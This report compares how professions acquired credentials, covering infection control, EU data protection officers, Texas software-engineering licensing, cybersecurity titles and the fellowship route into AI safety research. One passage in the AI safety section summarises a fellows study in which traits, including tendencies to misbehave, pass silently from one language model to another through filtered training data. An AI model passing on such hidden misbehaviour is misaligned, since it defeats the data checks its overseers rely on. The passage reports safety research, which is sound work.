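Hospitals began infection-control programmes in the 1950s. In 1965 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started a research project in eight community hospitals that greatly influenced how infection control developed. The CDC also started short courses for infection-control staff and set up a network of volunteer hospitals that reported their infections every month.

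In 1976 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, added an infection surveillance and control programme to its standards. Accreditation matters to hospitals because Medicare accepts it as evidence that they meet its conditions. *The "hospital epidemiologist" in U.S. hospitals, 1976-1977* (Haley, 1980) found that the people running the new programmes had very different backgrounds. The field had no examination that hospitals could use to judge their competence.

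### What SENIC measured

CDC had meanwhile started the Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control (SENIC) to find out whether infection control programmes reduced nosocomial infections, meaning those that patients catch in hospital. The researchers used a questionnaire to score American hospitals on how actively they looked for infections and how hard they tried to control them. They sorted the hospitals into 16 groups by these scores and drew a random sample of 338 from the groups. They then reviewed the records of more than 339,000 patients admitted either in 1970, before most of the programmes existed, or in 1975 and 1976, and compared how infection rates had changed in hospitals with strong, weak or no programmes.

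*The efficacy of infection surveillance and control programs in preventing nosocomial infections* (Haley, Culver and colleagues, 1985) reported the results for urinary tract infections, surgical wound infections, pneumonia and bloodstream infections. Hospitals with the most effective programmes cut their infection rates by 32%. In hospitals without effective programmes, the rate rose by 18% between 1970 and 1976.

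CDC's *Public Health Focus* lists what an effective programme had:

- strong surveillance together with vigorous efforts at control
- at least one full-time infection-control practitioner for every 250 beds
- a trained hospital epidemiologist, normally a physician
- for surgical wounds, a system for telling surgeons their own infection rates

The best combination varied among the four types of infection, and only 0.2% of hospitals had programmes that were effective against all of them. As a result, the country prevented about 6% of its roughly two million hospital infections a year, when it could have prevented 32%.

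Clinical informatics lacks a study like this one, which measured an outcome that patients care about, compared hospitals over time and used a large random sample. But the study was observational, so the hospitals chose how much to spend on infection control, and those that spent more may have been improving in other ways. The researchers adjusted for differences between hospitals and their patients, but only for those they had recorded. The records may also have biased the result, though probably against infection control, since a hospital that looks harder for infections is likely to record more of them.

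SENIC's results support having enough trained staff who work with doctors and surgeons. They can't show the effect of training alone, because it came together with surveillance and staffing. They also can't show the effect of certification, which did not exist during the years the study covered.

### After the evidence

Hospitals were slow to copy the best programmes. *Update from the SENIC project. Hospital infection control* (1985) reports that, by a 1983 survey, they had increased their surveillance and control, but the share of infections prevented had risen only from 6% to 9%. Many hospitals still had too few practitioners or no trained epidemiologist. Telling a senior surgeon that too many of his patients are getting infections is harder for an infection-control nurse than counting the infections, and the share of hospitals that reported infection rates to individual surgeons fell from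 19% to 13%.

The financial case for infection-control programmes should have helped them. In 1985 prices, a programme cost about $60,000 for every 250 beds, or $243 million for the whole country. Hospital infections cost about $4 billion, so the programmes would pay for themselves by preventing 6% of infections. Preventing 32% would save about $1.3 billion, five times the programmes' cost. In 1983 Medicare also began paying hospitals a fixed price for each kind of admission, so hospitals bore most of the cost of treating infections they had caused. Informaticians have no comparable financial argument.

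The federal government went further in 1986, when it made infection control a separate condition for hospitals to participate in Medicare and required them to designate an infection control officer. Since 2019, hospitals have had to appoint someone qualified through education, training, experience or certification. Nursing homes must also have an infection preventionist.

Certification began between these requirements, in 1983, when the Certification Board of Infection Control and Epidemiology held its first examination. That was seven years after the Joint Commission's standard and two years before Haley and colleagues published their main results. Holders must renew the certificate every five years. Nurses, microbiologists, physicians and others can all take the same examination, an approach that AMIA's health informatics certificate also tried. The infection control certificate survived,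 probably because hospitals needed somebody in the post and the certificate was a convenient way to show an inspector that the person was qualified. But certification is only one of four ways to qualify under Medicare's rule, so a hospital may appoint somebody without it.

### The data protection officer in EU law

A data protection officer (DPO) advises an organisation on using personal data lawfully and checks whether it does so. The job requires knowledge of law and enough technical understanding to follow where data go. A 1977 German law required many companies to appoint a DPO. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, extended the requirement across the Union.

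Article 37 requires public bodies to have a DPO, except courts acting in their judicial role. It also requires one for organisations whose core activities involve regular, large-scale monitoring of people, such as a company that tracks phone users' locations to sell advertising, and for those whose core activities involve large-scale use of sensitive data, such as a hospital. Keeping employees' sick notes does not mean a factory needs a DPO, because the notes are incidental to its business. Countries can require DPOs in more cases, and Germany still does.

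The same article requires the organisation to choose someone with "expert knowledge of data protection law and practices". It does not mention a degree, an examination or a register. The DPO can be an employee or an outside contractor, and a group of companies can share one.

Article 38 protects the DPO's independence. The organisation has to involve the DPO early in anything that concerns personal data, and give the DPO access to the data and the resources the job needs. It may not instruct the DPO on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the DPO for doing it. The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management. DPOs may have other duties, as long as these do not create a conflict of interests.

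Under Article 39 of the GDPR, the data protection officer (DPO) advises the organisation and its staff, monitors compliance, including through training and audits, advises on assessments of risky projects, and acts as the contact point for the regulator. The DPO does not approve projects, so managers can reject the advice and go ahead, and the organisation remains legally responsible. England's clinical safety officers have weaker protection against their employers but more formal power, because they must approve software before it goes live.

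### Are data protection officers competent and independent?

The GDPR has no test of competence for data protection officers (DPOs), so each organisation judges for itself whether its DPO is expert enough, at least until a regulator asks. Several bodies offer voluntary certificates, and the French and Spanish regulators have set standards for certifying DPOs, but an organisation can lawfully appoint someone who has no certificate. Laws that require audits of AI systems have the same problem if they don't define what makes an auditor competent.

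The largest body of evidence comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. In 2023 they sent out a questionnaire about the position and resources of data protection officers (DPOs). *EDPB coordinated enforcement sheds light on DPO compliance*, published by IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports 17,490 responses, 15,108 from organisations and only 2,382 from DPOs. The EDPB's report, adopted in January 2024, lists obstacles that DPOs face and recommends strengthening the role. Resources and training seemed to be falling behind the growing complexity of the job.

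These answers probably make things look better than they are, because most came from organisations describing their own compliance to the authority that can fine them, and nobody tested what the DPOs knew. The Confederation of European Data Protection Organisations (CEDPO) surveyed more than 1,100 DPOs in 2024 and also concluded that their independence and resources need better safeguards. CEDPO's members are DPO associations, which have an interest in that conclusion, but the DPOs' answers did not go to a regulator.

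A data protection officer (DPO) can lose independence by holding another role in the same organisation. In 2020 the Belgian regulator fined a company €50,000 because its DPO also headed compliance, risk management and audit, and so had to check decisions made in those departments. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the chip maker X-FAB Dresden, that a DPO has a conflict of interest if another role involves deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data. This rules out many of the people a small organisation would naturally choose, such as the head of IT.

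Protection from dismissal has held up better in court. In 2022 the Court of Justice let Germany keep a stricter rule that requires employers to have a serious reason to dismiss a DPO, even if the reason is unrelated to data protection. But a DPO can keep the post and still lose all influence if managers stop asking for advice or never provide enough staff, and that is much harder to prove in court than a dismissal.

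### Requirements and credentials compared

How much a legal requirement helps certificate holders depends on its wording. In some American jurisdictions a physicist can't practise without the ABR's certificate, so the board decides who enters the profession. The mammography rule accepts a state licence instead, and Medicare's infection-control rule accepts education, training or experience. The GDPR requires expertise but lets the employer judge who has it. Stricter rules make it harder to appoint someone incompetent, but they also give more power to whoever controls the examination and the training places.

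| | Source of demand | Time taken | Did the credential come before the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical physics | Federal radiation and mammography rules, state licensing | 58 years from the first certification programme (1934) to the mammography act (1992), and another 22 until residencies became compulsory (2014) | Yes, by decades |
| Infection prevention | The hospital accreditor, then Medicare, with SENIC's evidence arriving in between | About 20 years from the programmes of the 1950s to the accreditor's standard (1976) | No, the first examination was in 1983 |
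| Data protection officers | German law, then the GDPR | 41 years from the German law (1977) to the EU-wide requirement (2018) | No, and certificates are still voluntary |

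## Why did software engineering and cybersecurity not settle on a single licence?

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. A national licensing examination was introduced in 2013 but ended in 2019 because so few people took it. Cybersecurity workers can choose among many private certificates, and in Britain they can also apply for chartered titles, but neither the United States nor Britain generally requires a licence to do the work. Neither field settled on a single licence most likely because no law bars people without the credential and few customers turn them away. Many experts also doubted that a licence could show what the public would assume it showed.

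### Texas and the computer scientists

American states license professional engineers (PEs), who may use that title and sell engineering services to the public. The model law that engineers' societies promote requires an accredited four-year degree, an eight-hour exam on engineering fundamentals, four years of experience, a second exam on professional practice, and references from other PEs.

In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers decided to issue licences in software engineering. It asked the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, and the computer society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to help with an examination. The two societies had been trying since 1993 to make software engineering a profession. Their joint projects covered a code of ethics, recommended curricula and a statement of the field's knowledge,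 so by Wilensky's checklist the occupation was making good progress.

ACM appointed a panel to advise on licensing. According to *Not Now, Not Like This*, which sets out the reasoning of ACM's governing council, the panel asked the Texas officials why they wanted to license software engineers, and they replied, "To assure the public safety". The panel concluded that nobody knew how to write a test that would do that. There was no building code for programs, and engineers did not even have the vocabulary to discuss whether a program was structurally sound. The council feared that ACM's help would lull people into believing that such a test was possible, a worry that also applies to proposals to license AI engineers. In May 1999 the council declared licensing premature. In June 2000 ACM left its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee's work had become too closely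 tied to the Texas licence.

Part of the dispute was a contest over territory of the kind Abbott described. Engineering boards claimed the work, and computer scientists refused to give it up. Two Canadian engineering bodies had sued Memorial University of Newfoundland for running a software engineering programme outside its engineering college. Several members of ACM's council worried that groups dependent on licence and accreditation fees would see programmers as a source of growth.

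ACM also set up a task force on safety-critical software, such as the code in aircraft and medical implants. The task force unanimously opposed PE licensing, and its chairs, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, explain why in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*. Many of the objections were practical. The fundamentals examination covered thermodynamics and fluid mechanics, which few computer science students take. A discipline could have its own section of that examination only if at least 100 accredited departments taught it, and the task force knew of no accredited undergraduate degree in software engineering. The examiners had also switched to multiple-choice questions after candidates went to court over subjective marking, and the task force doubted that such questions could test the ability to build a safe system.

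Other objections would have applied even to a perfect examination. Nearly all states exempt engineers who work for companies or the federal government from licensing, and that includes almost everyone who writes safety-critical software. The examiners also set the pass mark at minimal competence, which would do little to make software that keeps a patient alive safer.

Knight and Leveson also expected licensing to bring lawsuits. American courts had consistently rejected malpractice claims against software engineers because software engineering was not a licensed profession. A licence would probably remove that protection, and malpractice insurance in some professions cost as much as $50,000 a year. Juries and insurers might then decide what counted as good engineering. This would hurt software engineers, but it is less clear that it would hurt the public, who would gain someone to hold responsible.

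The task force wanted ACM and others to consider alternatives to licensing, including government regulation, independent inspection of software, and pressure from insurers. Most of these apply to the product or the company rather than the individual engineer.

### An examination with about fifteen candidates a year

Supporters of licensing continued without ACM. Texas at first let people qualify on experience alone, but it ended that route in 2006, and candidates then had to take an examination in another branch of engineering. From 2007, the Texas board, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) and two IEEE bodies campaigned for software licensing. They developed a software examination with the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the PE examinations, and candidates first took it in 2013.

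NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that 81 people took the exam in its first five annual sittings. Examiners review any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and in February 2018 they decided that the April 2019 sitting would be the last. NCEES had 19 registrations for the 2018 sitting, so the total was probably a little over 100.

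NSPE compared the software examination with others that took place once a year:

| PE examination, April 2017 | First-time candidates |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 317 |
| Architectural | 90 |
| Industrial and systems | 65 |
| Naval architecture and marine | 55 |
| Agricultural and biological | 37 |
| Software | 15 |

Expectations for licensing were once much higher. MCP Magazine's *Is Certification the Answer?* (2001) quotes a forecast by McConnell, a writer on software development, that perhaps 5–10% of working programmers would eventually hold an engineering licence. At the lower figure, a million programmers would include 50,000 licence holders.

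### Why so few people took it

ACM opposed licensing mainly on the grounds that the field's knowledge was too unsettled. That does not explain why so few people took the examination that other engineers had managed to write. Clinical informatics also changes quickly, yet several hundred physicians a year sat its examination. Unsettled knowledge probably hurt licensing more indirectly, because legislators had little reason to require a licensed engineer's signature on a program when leading computer scientists said the signature would prove nothing.

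Some supporters of licensing agree that the effort to write down the field's knowledge went wrong. Parnas (2021), in *Software Engineering*, argues that the list of relevant facts is huge, goes out of date within a few years, and depends too much on particular tools. Parnas would define the profession by what its members must be able to do, much as the informaticians did when they based their revised outline on tasks.

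The exemption for company employees is a better explanation. Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton confirm in *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* that many states have it in law, but it covers other engineers too. MCP Magazine reports that only 8% of chemical engineers are licensed. Their examination still drew 21 times as many first-time candidates in 2017 as the software one, although far more Americans develop software. The exemption reduces demand for any engineering licence, so something else must account for the gap between software and chemical engineering.

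Another possible reason is the fundamentals examination, which software engineers had to pass before they could take their own. IEEE-USA points out that many competent software engineers don't have the background for it. Texas provides a rough test, because until 2006 people there could get a licence without sitting any examination. *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, written four years after the Texas decision, found that licensing had had "practically no effect". The two professors who wrote it said that no student had asked them about licensing, and that it was basically invisible in Texas software companies. They had been sceptics from the start and relied on their own contacts, so this is weak evidence, although they also reported that the harm they had expected from licensing had not happened.

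The remaining explanation is demand for licences. State agencies approve the designs of roads and buildings, and only a PE can submit them. A civil engineering firm therefore needs at least one PE, though everyone else on a project can be unlicensed. About 40% of civil engineers held a licence in 2001, the highest share in any branch, according to Knight and Leveson. No agency asked for a PE's signature on software. Tim Miller, the examiners' director of exam services, told NSPE that it was "tough to get people to take the exam" if the state boards were not regulating the work. Parnas thinks that without a law requiring licensed developers, other progress on licensing is almost inconsequential.

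Lack of demand best fits the evidence, since it explains both the indifference in Texas before 2006 and the shortage of examination candidates after 2013. But it is connected to the other explanations. The exemption is one reason the law fails to create demand, and unsettled knowledge makes a stronger law hard to defend. If a state had required a licensed engineer to approve the software in insulin pumps, the examination would almost certainly have had enough candidates. It is unclear whether the pumps would have been safer. ACM raised that question about licensing in 1999, and the examination ended too soon to help answer it.

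Software engineers who want a licence can still take the computer engineering examination, which includes some software design. Rice University renamed its software engineering course "software construction".

### The 2013 report on cybersecurity

In 2013 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on scientific questions, considered whether cybersecurity should become a profession. The Department of Homeland Security paid for the study. The committee gathered most of its evidence at three workshops, where it heard "almost every imaginable point of view", according to its report, *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013).

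The committee recommended that governments and others professionalise an occupation only if it meets two conditions:

1. The occupation is well defined. It has stable knowledge and skills, stable roles with clear boundaries, career ladders that connect to the credentials, and agreed ethical standards.
2. There is credible evidence of a problem with the workforce, such as missing skills, doubts about practitioners' legitimacy or concerns about accountability.

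Even then, the benefits have to outweigh the costs. The National Research Council suggests asking whether the new barriers would keep out too many people and whether employers would trust the credential too much. It also warns that a standard may be out of date before everyone agrees on it, or may discourage people from learning anything beyond it.

The committee thought cybersecurity as a whole did not meet the first condition. Some people do the work full time in expert teams, while others are general IT staff with security as one duty among many. The roles also overlap, so a security specialist might recommend a change to a network and an engineer with no security title might make it. Technologies and threats were changing too quickly for the rigid rules that usually come with professional status. Employers in 2013 also wanted more security workers than they could find, and some of the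 best had taught themselves by hacking, so an entry requirement could have excluded people they needed.

The committee repeated ACM's argument about licensing. A licensed civil engineer can say with some confidence that a bridge will stand under stated conditions, but security engineers have no equivalent knowledge and face opponents who adapt. The committee thought it was too early for a general licence and left open whether one might be useful later.

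The requirement for stability may be too strict. Clinical informatics would probably have failed it in 2009, yet its outline and examination then helped to define the job. If every occupation had to wait for firm boundaries, some would lose a useful way of establishing them. The requirement is easier to defend for compulsory licences, which do much more harm than voluntary certificates if the standard is wrong.

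The committee found a compelling and widely accepted case for professionalising only one specialty, digital forensics, which is the recovery of evidence from computers for use in court. Legal procedure defines the work fairly narrowly, and an expert witness has to convince a judge. Even here, two federal organisations told the committee they had opposite policies on certification. One wanted all its examiners certified so that courts would believe them, while the other discouraged certification because a capable examiner might fail a test and an opposing lawyer could then use the failure in court.

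### Private certificates and the Pentagon

Private certificates were already common by then, and Homeland Security had built a searchable catalogue of them to help workers and employers choose. The best-known general one is the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP), offered by the private association ISC2. Many others cover a single specialty.

Cybersecurity has no equivalent of the American Board of Medical Specialties to decide which certificates deserve recognition. The National Research Council distinguishes certificates, which usually show that someone passed a course and last for life, from certifications, which require a formal examination, expire unless renewed, and can be withdrawn for misconduct. Applicants may list both on a CV, and an employer without a security expert will find them hard to tell apart.

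The US Defense Department guaranteed a market for some of these credentials by requiring them. As of 2013, staff whose jobs involved protecting its information needed certifications such as the CISSP, although the department was already reviewing the requirement. As an employer, it could do this without persuading any legislature that the whole field needed a licence. Medicare had used its power as a payer in a similar way for infection prevention. In software engineering, no employer of that size seems to have asked for the PE licence.

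A rule like this works quickly but gives a lot of influence to whichever private bodies the employer chooses. It applies only to that employer's staff, so other organisations could still hire self-taught people. This limits the damage if the certificates measure the wrong things.

### Britain's chartered titles

Britain has tried to organise its cybersecurity certificates under one body. The UK Cyber Security Council began work in 2021 and received a royal charter in 2022. The UK government has since treated it as a model for AI assurance. The council sets a single standard for competence and ethics, keeps a public register, and awards four titles: Associate, Practitioner, Principal and Chartered Cyber Security Professional. The Associate title, for people seeking their first job in the field, opened to general applications in April 2026 (Salivio, 2026, *UK cyber council launches title for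 first-time entrants*).

The Council left the existing certifiers in place. Four organisations, including ISC2, assess candidates for its titles under licence, and it is working out how existing certificates correspond to its own standard. People register in one of eight specialisms, such as incident response or security testing, which partly answers the American committee's objection to treating the field as one occupation. The Council also has no monopoly, as The Cyber Scheme's *Establishing Chartership in the cyber security industry* counts three chartered bodies in the field, one of which also assesses candidates for the Council.

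Take-up is growing from a very low base. The pilot schemes registered a first group of just over 100 people, according to National Technology's *Cyber Security Council welcomes first cohort of chartered professionals*. The UK Cyber Security Council's *Trustee Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2025* (2025) records that the Council added 386 people that year, up from 231 the year before. The Council's chief operating officer, Vanessa Henneker, says in *Tackling the Cyber Skills Gap* that the register had reached 1,000 by the end of 2025. That figure covers every title, so fewer people hold the top title, Chartered.

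The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* estimates that about 143,000 people worked in cyber security at the end of 2024, so the register covers about 0.7% of them. It covers only 1.4% of the 69,900 cyber security professionals in a narrower official count, which leaves out many people whose main occupation is classified under another heading. Lack of awareness is unlikely to be the main reason so few have registered, since 69% of cyber security firms had heard of the Council.

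Much of this take-up depends on public money. In the year to March 2025, two government schemes helped 306 people with the cost of registration. That is about four-fifths of the number who joined the register, though the two groups may not match exactly. The titles brought in £223,490, about 15% of the Council's £1.5 million income, and most of the rest came from a government grant that will shrink over three years. The trustees warned of a "material uncertainty" over whether commercial income would grow as forecast.

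The UK Cyber Security Council wants the law to create the demand that its titles lack, and its stated ambition is that every cyber professional should have to register. In January 2026 it asked a parliamentary committee to write its titles into twelve clauses of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends security duties to more of the companies that run essential digital services. Most of the proposed wording was mild. Companies and regulators would assess staff "with regard to" the titles, and the covering note denied that this would mandate a single route to qualification. But the Council described its amendment on firms that manage other companies' IT as "requiring" them to staff their risk management with people who hold its titles.

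Under a strict reading of that amendment, there would soon be too few registered people to do the work. At 386 new registrations a year, registering even a tenth of the workforce would take more than 30 years. The Council could speed this up by making it easier for experienced workers to register, as the informatics boards did, but someone would still have to assess them all. The trustees already list not finding enough assessment capacity among the Council's main risks.

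### Do the certificates show skill?

The evidence on this is mostly opinion. Some people at the American committee's workshops said that a certification such as the CISSP showed that an applicant had a minimum level of knowledge. Others said that many highly qualified people had no certification, and that requiring one would needlessly shrink the pool of candidates. A few sometimes left certificates off their CVs because employers in some parts of the field valued experience or demonstrated ability more. The committee concluded that certificates help most where nobody at the employer can judge a candidate's skills. This makes them useful for screening applicants, but leaves open how well certified people do the job. The committee had planned to look at performance assessment but dropped the subject because nobody raised it at the workshops.

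British employers and recruiters interviewed for the UK government in autumn 2024 had similarly mixed views of the Council's standards. Some welcomed them as reassurance about job applicants, especially junior ones. Others worried about cost, overlap with certificates they already paid for, and how the Council would keep the standards up to date. One large security firm called them "something the industry doesn't necessarily need".

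The British workforce data suggest that employers rely more on experience than on any entry-level credential. About 2,500 people a year enter the job market through certificates and private training, compared with 6,000 graduates and 600 apprentices. But 63% of advertisements for core security jobs in 2024 asked for two to six years of experience, and the share open to people with less than a year had fallen from 25% to 17% since 2022. Of the people security firms hired, 52% were already in the field and only 15% were starting their careers. A certificate may still help a newcomer get an interview, but it evidently does not replace work experience.

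More firms are also reporting gaps in their own staff's technical skills, 28% in the 2025 survey compared with 18% in the 2021 one. This is very weak evidence about the Council's titles, which hardly anyone held at the time. But private certificates had been around for years, so the rise suggests that having plenty of them on the market has not been enough to close the gaps.

The value of a credential would be easier to test in cybersecurity than in informatics or medical physics. An employer could set up a copy of its network with known weaknesses, ask certified and uncertified staff with similar experience to find them, and have someone who does not know who is certified mark the results. Employers who pay for certificates would learn whether they are getting more skilled staff for the money.

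One of the American committee's reasons for caution, the shortage of security workers, has weakened since 2013, at least in Britain. The UK government's estimate of the yearly shortfall fell from 11,100 in its 2023 report to 3,800 in 2025, and advertisements for core security jobs fell by a third in 2024. Employment has grown slowly since. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) puts employment in security firms at about 69,600 full-time equivalents, up 3% in a year. An entry requirement does less harm when fewer posts are unfilled, but it would still fall hardest on the newcomers whom employers are already reluctant to hire.

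The committee's worry about obsolescence seems at least as serious now. In the 2025 survey, 53% of security firms said their staff used AI daily, and 65% expected to need more AI skills within a year. Any organisation that examines security workers has to decide how much to test AI skills and how soon to replace the questions.

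## How do people enter AI safety research without a credential?

AI safety research requires no licence, certificate or accredited qualification. A typical newcomer takes a short online course, spends about three months on a funded research placement under an experienced mentor, publishes the results, and finds a job largely on the mentor's recommendation. These placements are called fellowships, though no outside body accredits them the way ACGME accredits medical fellowships. In 2026 more than 20 research fellowships were on course to train 2,000 to 2,500 people, about as many as the whole field employed. Employers still complained that they could not find the people they needed.

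### How many people work on AI safety

Headcounts are rough because there is no register and people disagree about who counts. In October 2026 Dewi Erwan, chief executive of BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches introductory courses, spoke of "something like two to three thousand people" working full time to make AI go well. That could include campaigners, civil servants and recruiters as well as researchers.

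The most detailed count of full-time AI safety staff, from September 2025, came to about 1,100. Its compiler searched the web for AI safety organisations, looked through their websites and estimated how many full-time staff at each worked on safety. This gave about 600 people at 68 technical organisations and 500 at 45 organisations working on governance, policy or advocacy. The same person estimated 400 for 2022, so the field had grown by about 40% a year.

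That count was almost certainly too low. It left out most Chinese institutes and academics who do safety research under another name. It listed 10 people at one university centre, although a researcher at the centre counted 18, and it put Anthropic's technical safety staff at 40. Anthropic has since reported that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship programme and that over 35% of past fellows joined the company to work full time on safety, which would be around 70 people from that programme alone. Erwan's figure therefore seems reasonable for late 2026.

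BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* argues that the field needs 100,000 people by 2030. If the field has 2,500 people now and keeps growing by 40% a year, it will have about 10,000 by the end of 2030.

AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ many of these people. Others work for governments, including at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and the EU's AI Office. In the 2025 count, the institute had about 75 staff and the office about 50. Non-profits include METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to safely use models that may not be trustworthy. University groups tend to be small, often a professor and a few students.

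Company jobs that involve building safety methods into products are very hard for newcomers to get. In late 2025 MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a non-profit that runs one of the larger fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who distinguished these jobs from research. Companies mostly fill these product jobs with engineers they already employ, because the work takes years of industry experience and knowledge of the company's own systems.

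Companies and governments pay their own staff. Philanthropists pay for much of the rest of the field, including most of the training. MATS says it could not run its upcoming programmes without funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving probably supplies more than half of the field's philanthropic money.

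### Course, fellowship, paper, job

Many people start with BlueDot Impact, which grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. Its courses are free and online, and participants discuss the material in small groups. BlueDot says each course takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part time over several weeks. On its *About us* page, it reports 400 participants in 2022 and more than 10,000 people trained by 2026. The organisation has raised $71 million and gives grants to people changing careers.

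Some people then attend a bootcamp. ML4Good (2026) ran nine-day camps of about 20 people each in Britain and France and looked for applicants who had already taken a first step such as a BlueDot course. Participants paid for their own travel.

The fellowship is the main stage and the hardest to get into. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS offered 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or online, with a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and travel. Each fellow has a research manager and a mentor from an organisation such as Google DeepMind or the UK AI Security Institute. MATS began running three cohorts a year in 2026. Its autumn programme lasted ten weeks and paid $5,000 a month.

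Anthropic says applicants to its fellows programme don't need a doctorate, earlier machine learning experience or published papers. Fellows work for four months. Mentors pitch project ideas, and the fellows choose among them and shape the project with the mentor. Each fellow receives a stipend and about $15,000 a month for computing. When Anthropic announced the programme, it planned a pilot of only 10 to 15 fellows.

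Other programmes focus on policy or combine it with technical work. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs a three-month fellowship in London and Washington. Pivotal Research and BlueDot Impact's *Inside Pivotal* describes a nine-week fellowship in London whose alumni have gone on to GovAI, the UK AI Security Institute and MATS. So some people do a second fellowship before getting a job.

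| Programme | Length | People | Later work, by the programme's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact courses | 25–40 hours | More than 10,000 since 2022 | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" within six months |
| MATS | 10–12 weeks | About 120 a cohort | About 80% of alumni in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded an organisation or research team |
| Anthropic fellows | 4 months | More than 200 since early 2025 | More than 35% joined Anthropic |
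| GovAI fellowship | 3 months | 74 in 2025 | Destinations include Google DeepMind and the US Senate |

Fellows usually aim to produce a paper. In one Anthropic project, fellows gave a language model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of unrelated numbers. A second model trained on those numbers picked up the preference, but only when both models came from the same base model. Tendencies to misbehave spread in the same way, even after the fellows filtered the data. Results like this matter to anyone who trains one model on another's output. They also give newcomers work to show employers.

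More than 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from the fellowship. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, about 64% of 106 respondents had published something since the programme. The share was only 33–40% in the two latest cohorts, presumably because papers take time.

### From 2,203 applicants to about 100 researchers

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* is an unusually detailed account of how the program chose fellows for its summer 2026 cohort.

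| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS first used a language model to reject people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then used language models to score the remaining applications against written criteria. On the empirical track, which three-quarters of applicants chose, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS reduced the research mark by up to 40% for people whose experience was far from the projects they had applied for, so they could lose up to a fifth of the total marks.

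Mentors reviewed the remaining 804 people, invited 519 to an interview or a work test, and ranked 189. Of those ranked, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

If all 126 accepted and 80% of them go on to work in AI safety, about 100 of the original applicants, or one in 22, will have entered the field this way.

The 80% is the least certain number in that calculation. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), a report written for MATS under a forum name, gives a similar figure from MATS's 2024 survey, in which 78% of respondents were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. But only 72 people replied, or 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes. If none of the others worked in the field, the true figure would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. For the 2026 cohort, those extremes would mean 45 and 113 people.

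The 2025 survey doesn't narrow the range much. Its 123 respondents were volunteers, and MATS warns that they were probably its more successful alumni. The employment results are also inconsistent, since the cohort figures imply that about 95% of respondents worked at AI safety organisations, while the accompanying text gives 50–80%.

It can also be hard to tell safety work from other AI work. MATS found three early alumni who described their work as AI capabilities, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. Two of them were at Anthropic doing pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and one described the job as "alignment and pretraining".

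Even a perfect survey could not show how many of these people would have entered the field without the fellowship. MATS picks the strongest 6% of a large pool, and many of them were probably heading for a research job anyway. No programme in the table reports a control group. MATS could form a reasonable one from the people on its waiting list who never got a place, and compare their careers with those of the lowest-ranked people who did. Some people on the waiting list will join other fellowships, so the comparison would measure what MATS adds beyond the alternatives, which is probably what its funders want to know.

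BlueDot's 25% employment figure should be read even more cautiously. A quarter of 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, roughly the size of the entire field, but BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* says that only "100s" of the people BlueDot has trained now work on making AI go well. The 25% must therefore cover a smaller group of graduates or count many jobs outside AI safety as "impactful".

### What employers use instead of certificates

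The people MATS interviewed said the strongest evidence about a candidate is having worked with them directly, followed by an endorsement from a colleague whose judgement the employer already knows. They trusted both more than credentials, interviews or publications. They gave academic references much less weight, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". By contrast, a known safety researcher who has supervised twenty fellows can say where a candidate ranks among those fellows.

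The effect appears in fellowship admissions as well as hiring. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. Part of the gap exists because applicants who dropped out early often had given no references. Excluding them raises the second figure to about 9%.

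Such references may also go to people who are better prepared. Among empirical applicants who had reached the mentors, these references only weakly predicted who would be ranked. If you picked one ranked and one unranked applicant at random and used only the reference to guess which was ranked, you would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Published papers let strangers judge a researcher's work. According to MATS, fellows in its winter 2023–24 program named their publication record and funding as the biggest remaining obstacles to a career in the field. Papers are less useful for judging people who already work at AI companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that from about 2022 companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI restricted what their staff could publish. One former employee described OpenAI's review process as an "enormous apparatus"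 of policy, communications and legal staff. Someone may have done excellent work at such a company without publishing it, so a colleague's recommendation matters more.

Work tests are the closest thing the field has to an examination, but the evidence for them is mixed. MATS long used a commercial coding test from CodeSignal. In three cohorts, MATS (2026) found that high scorers were much more likely to get in, but among those admitted, scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. This is probably partly because the programme had already turned away most low scorers, so the remaining scores differed too little to predict much. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

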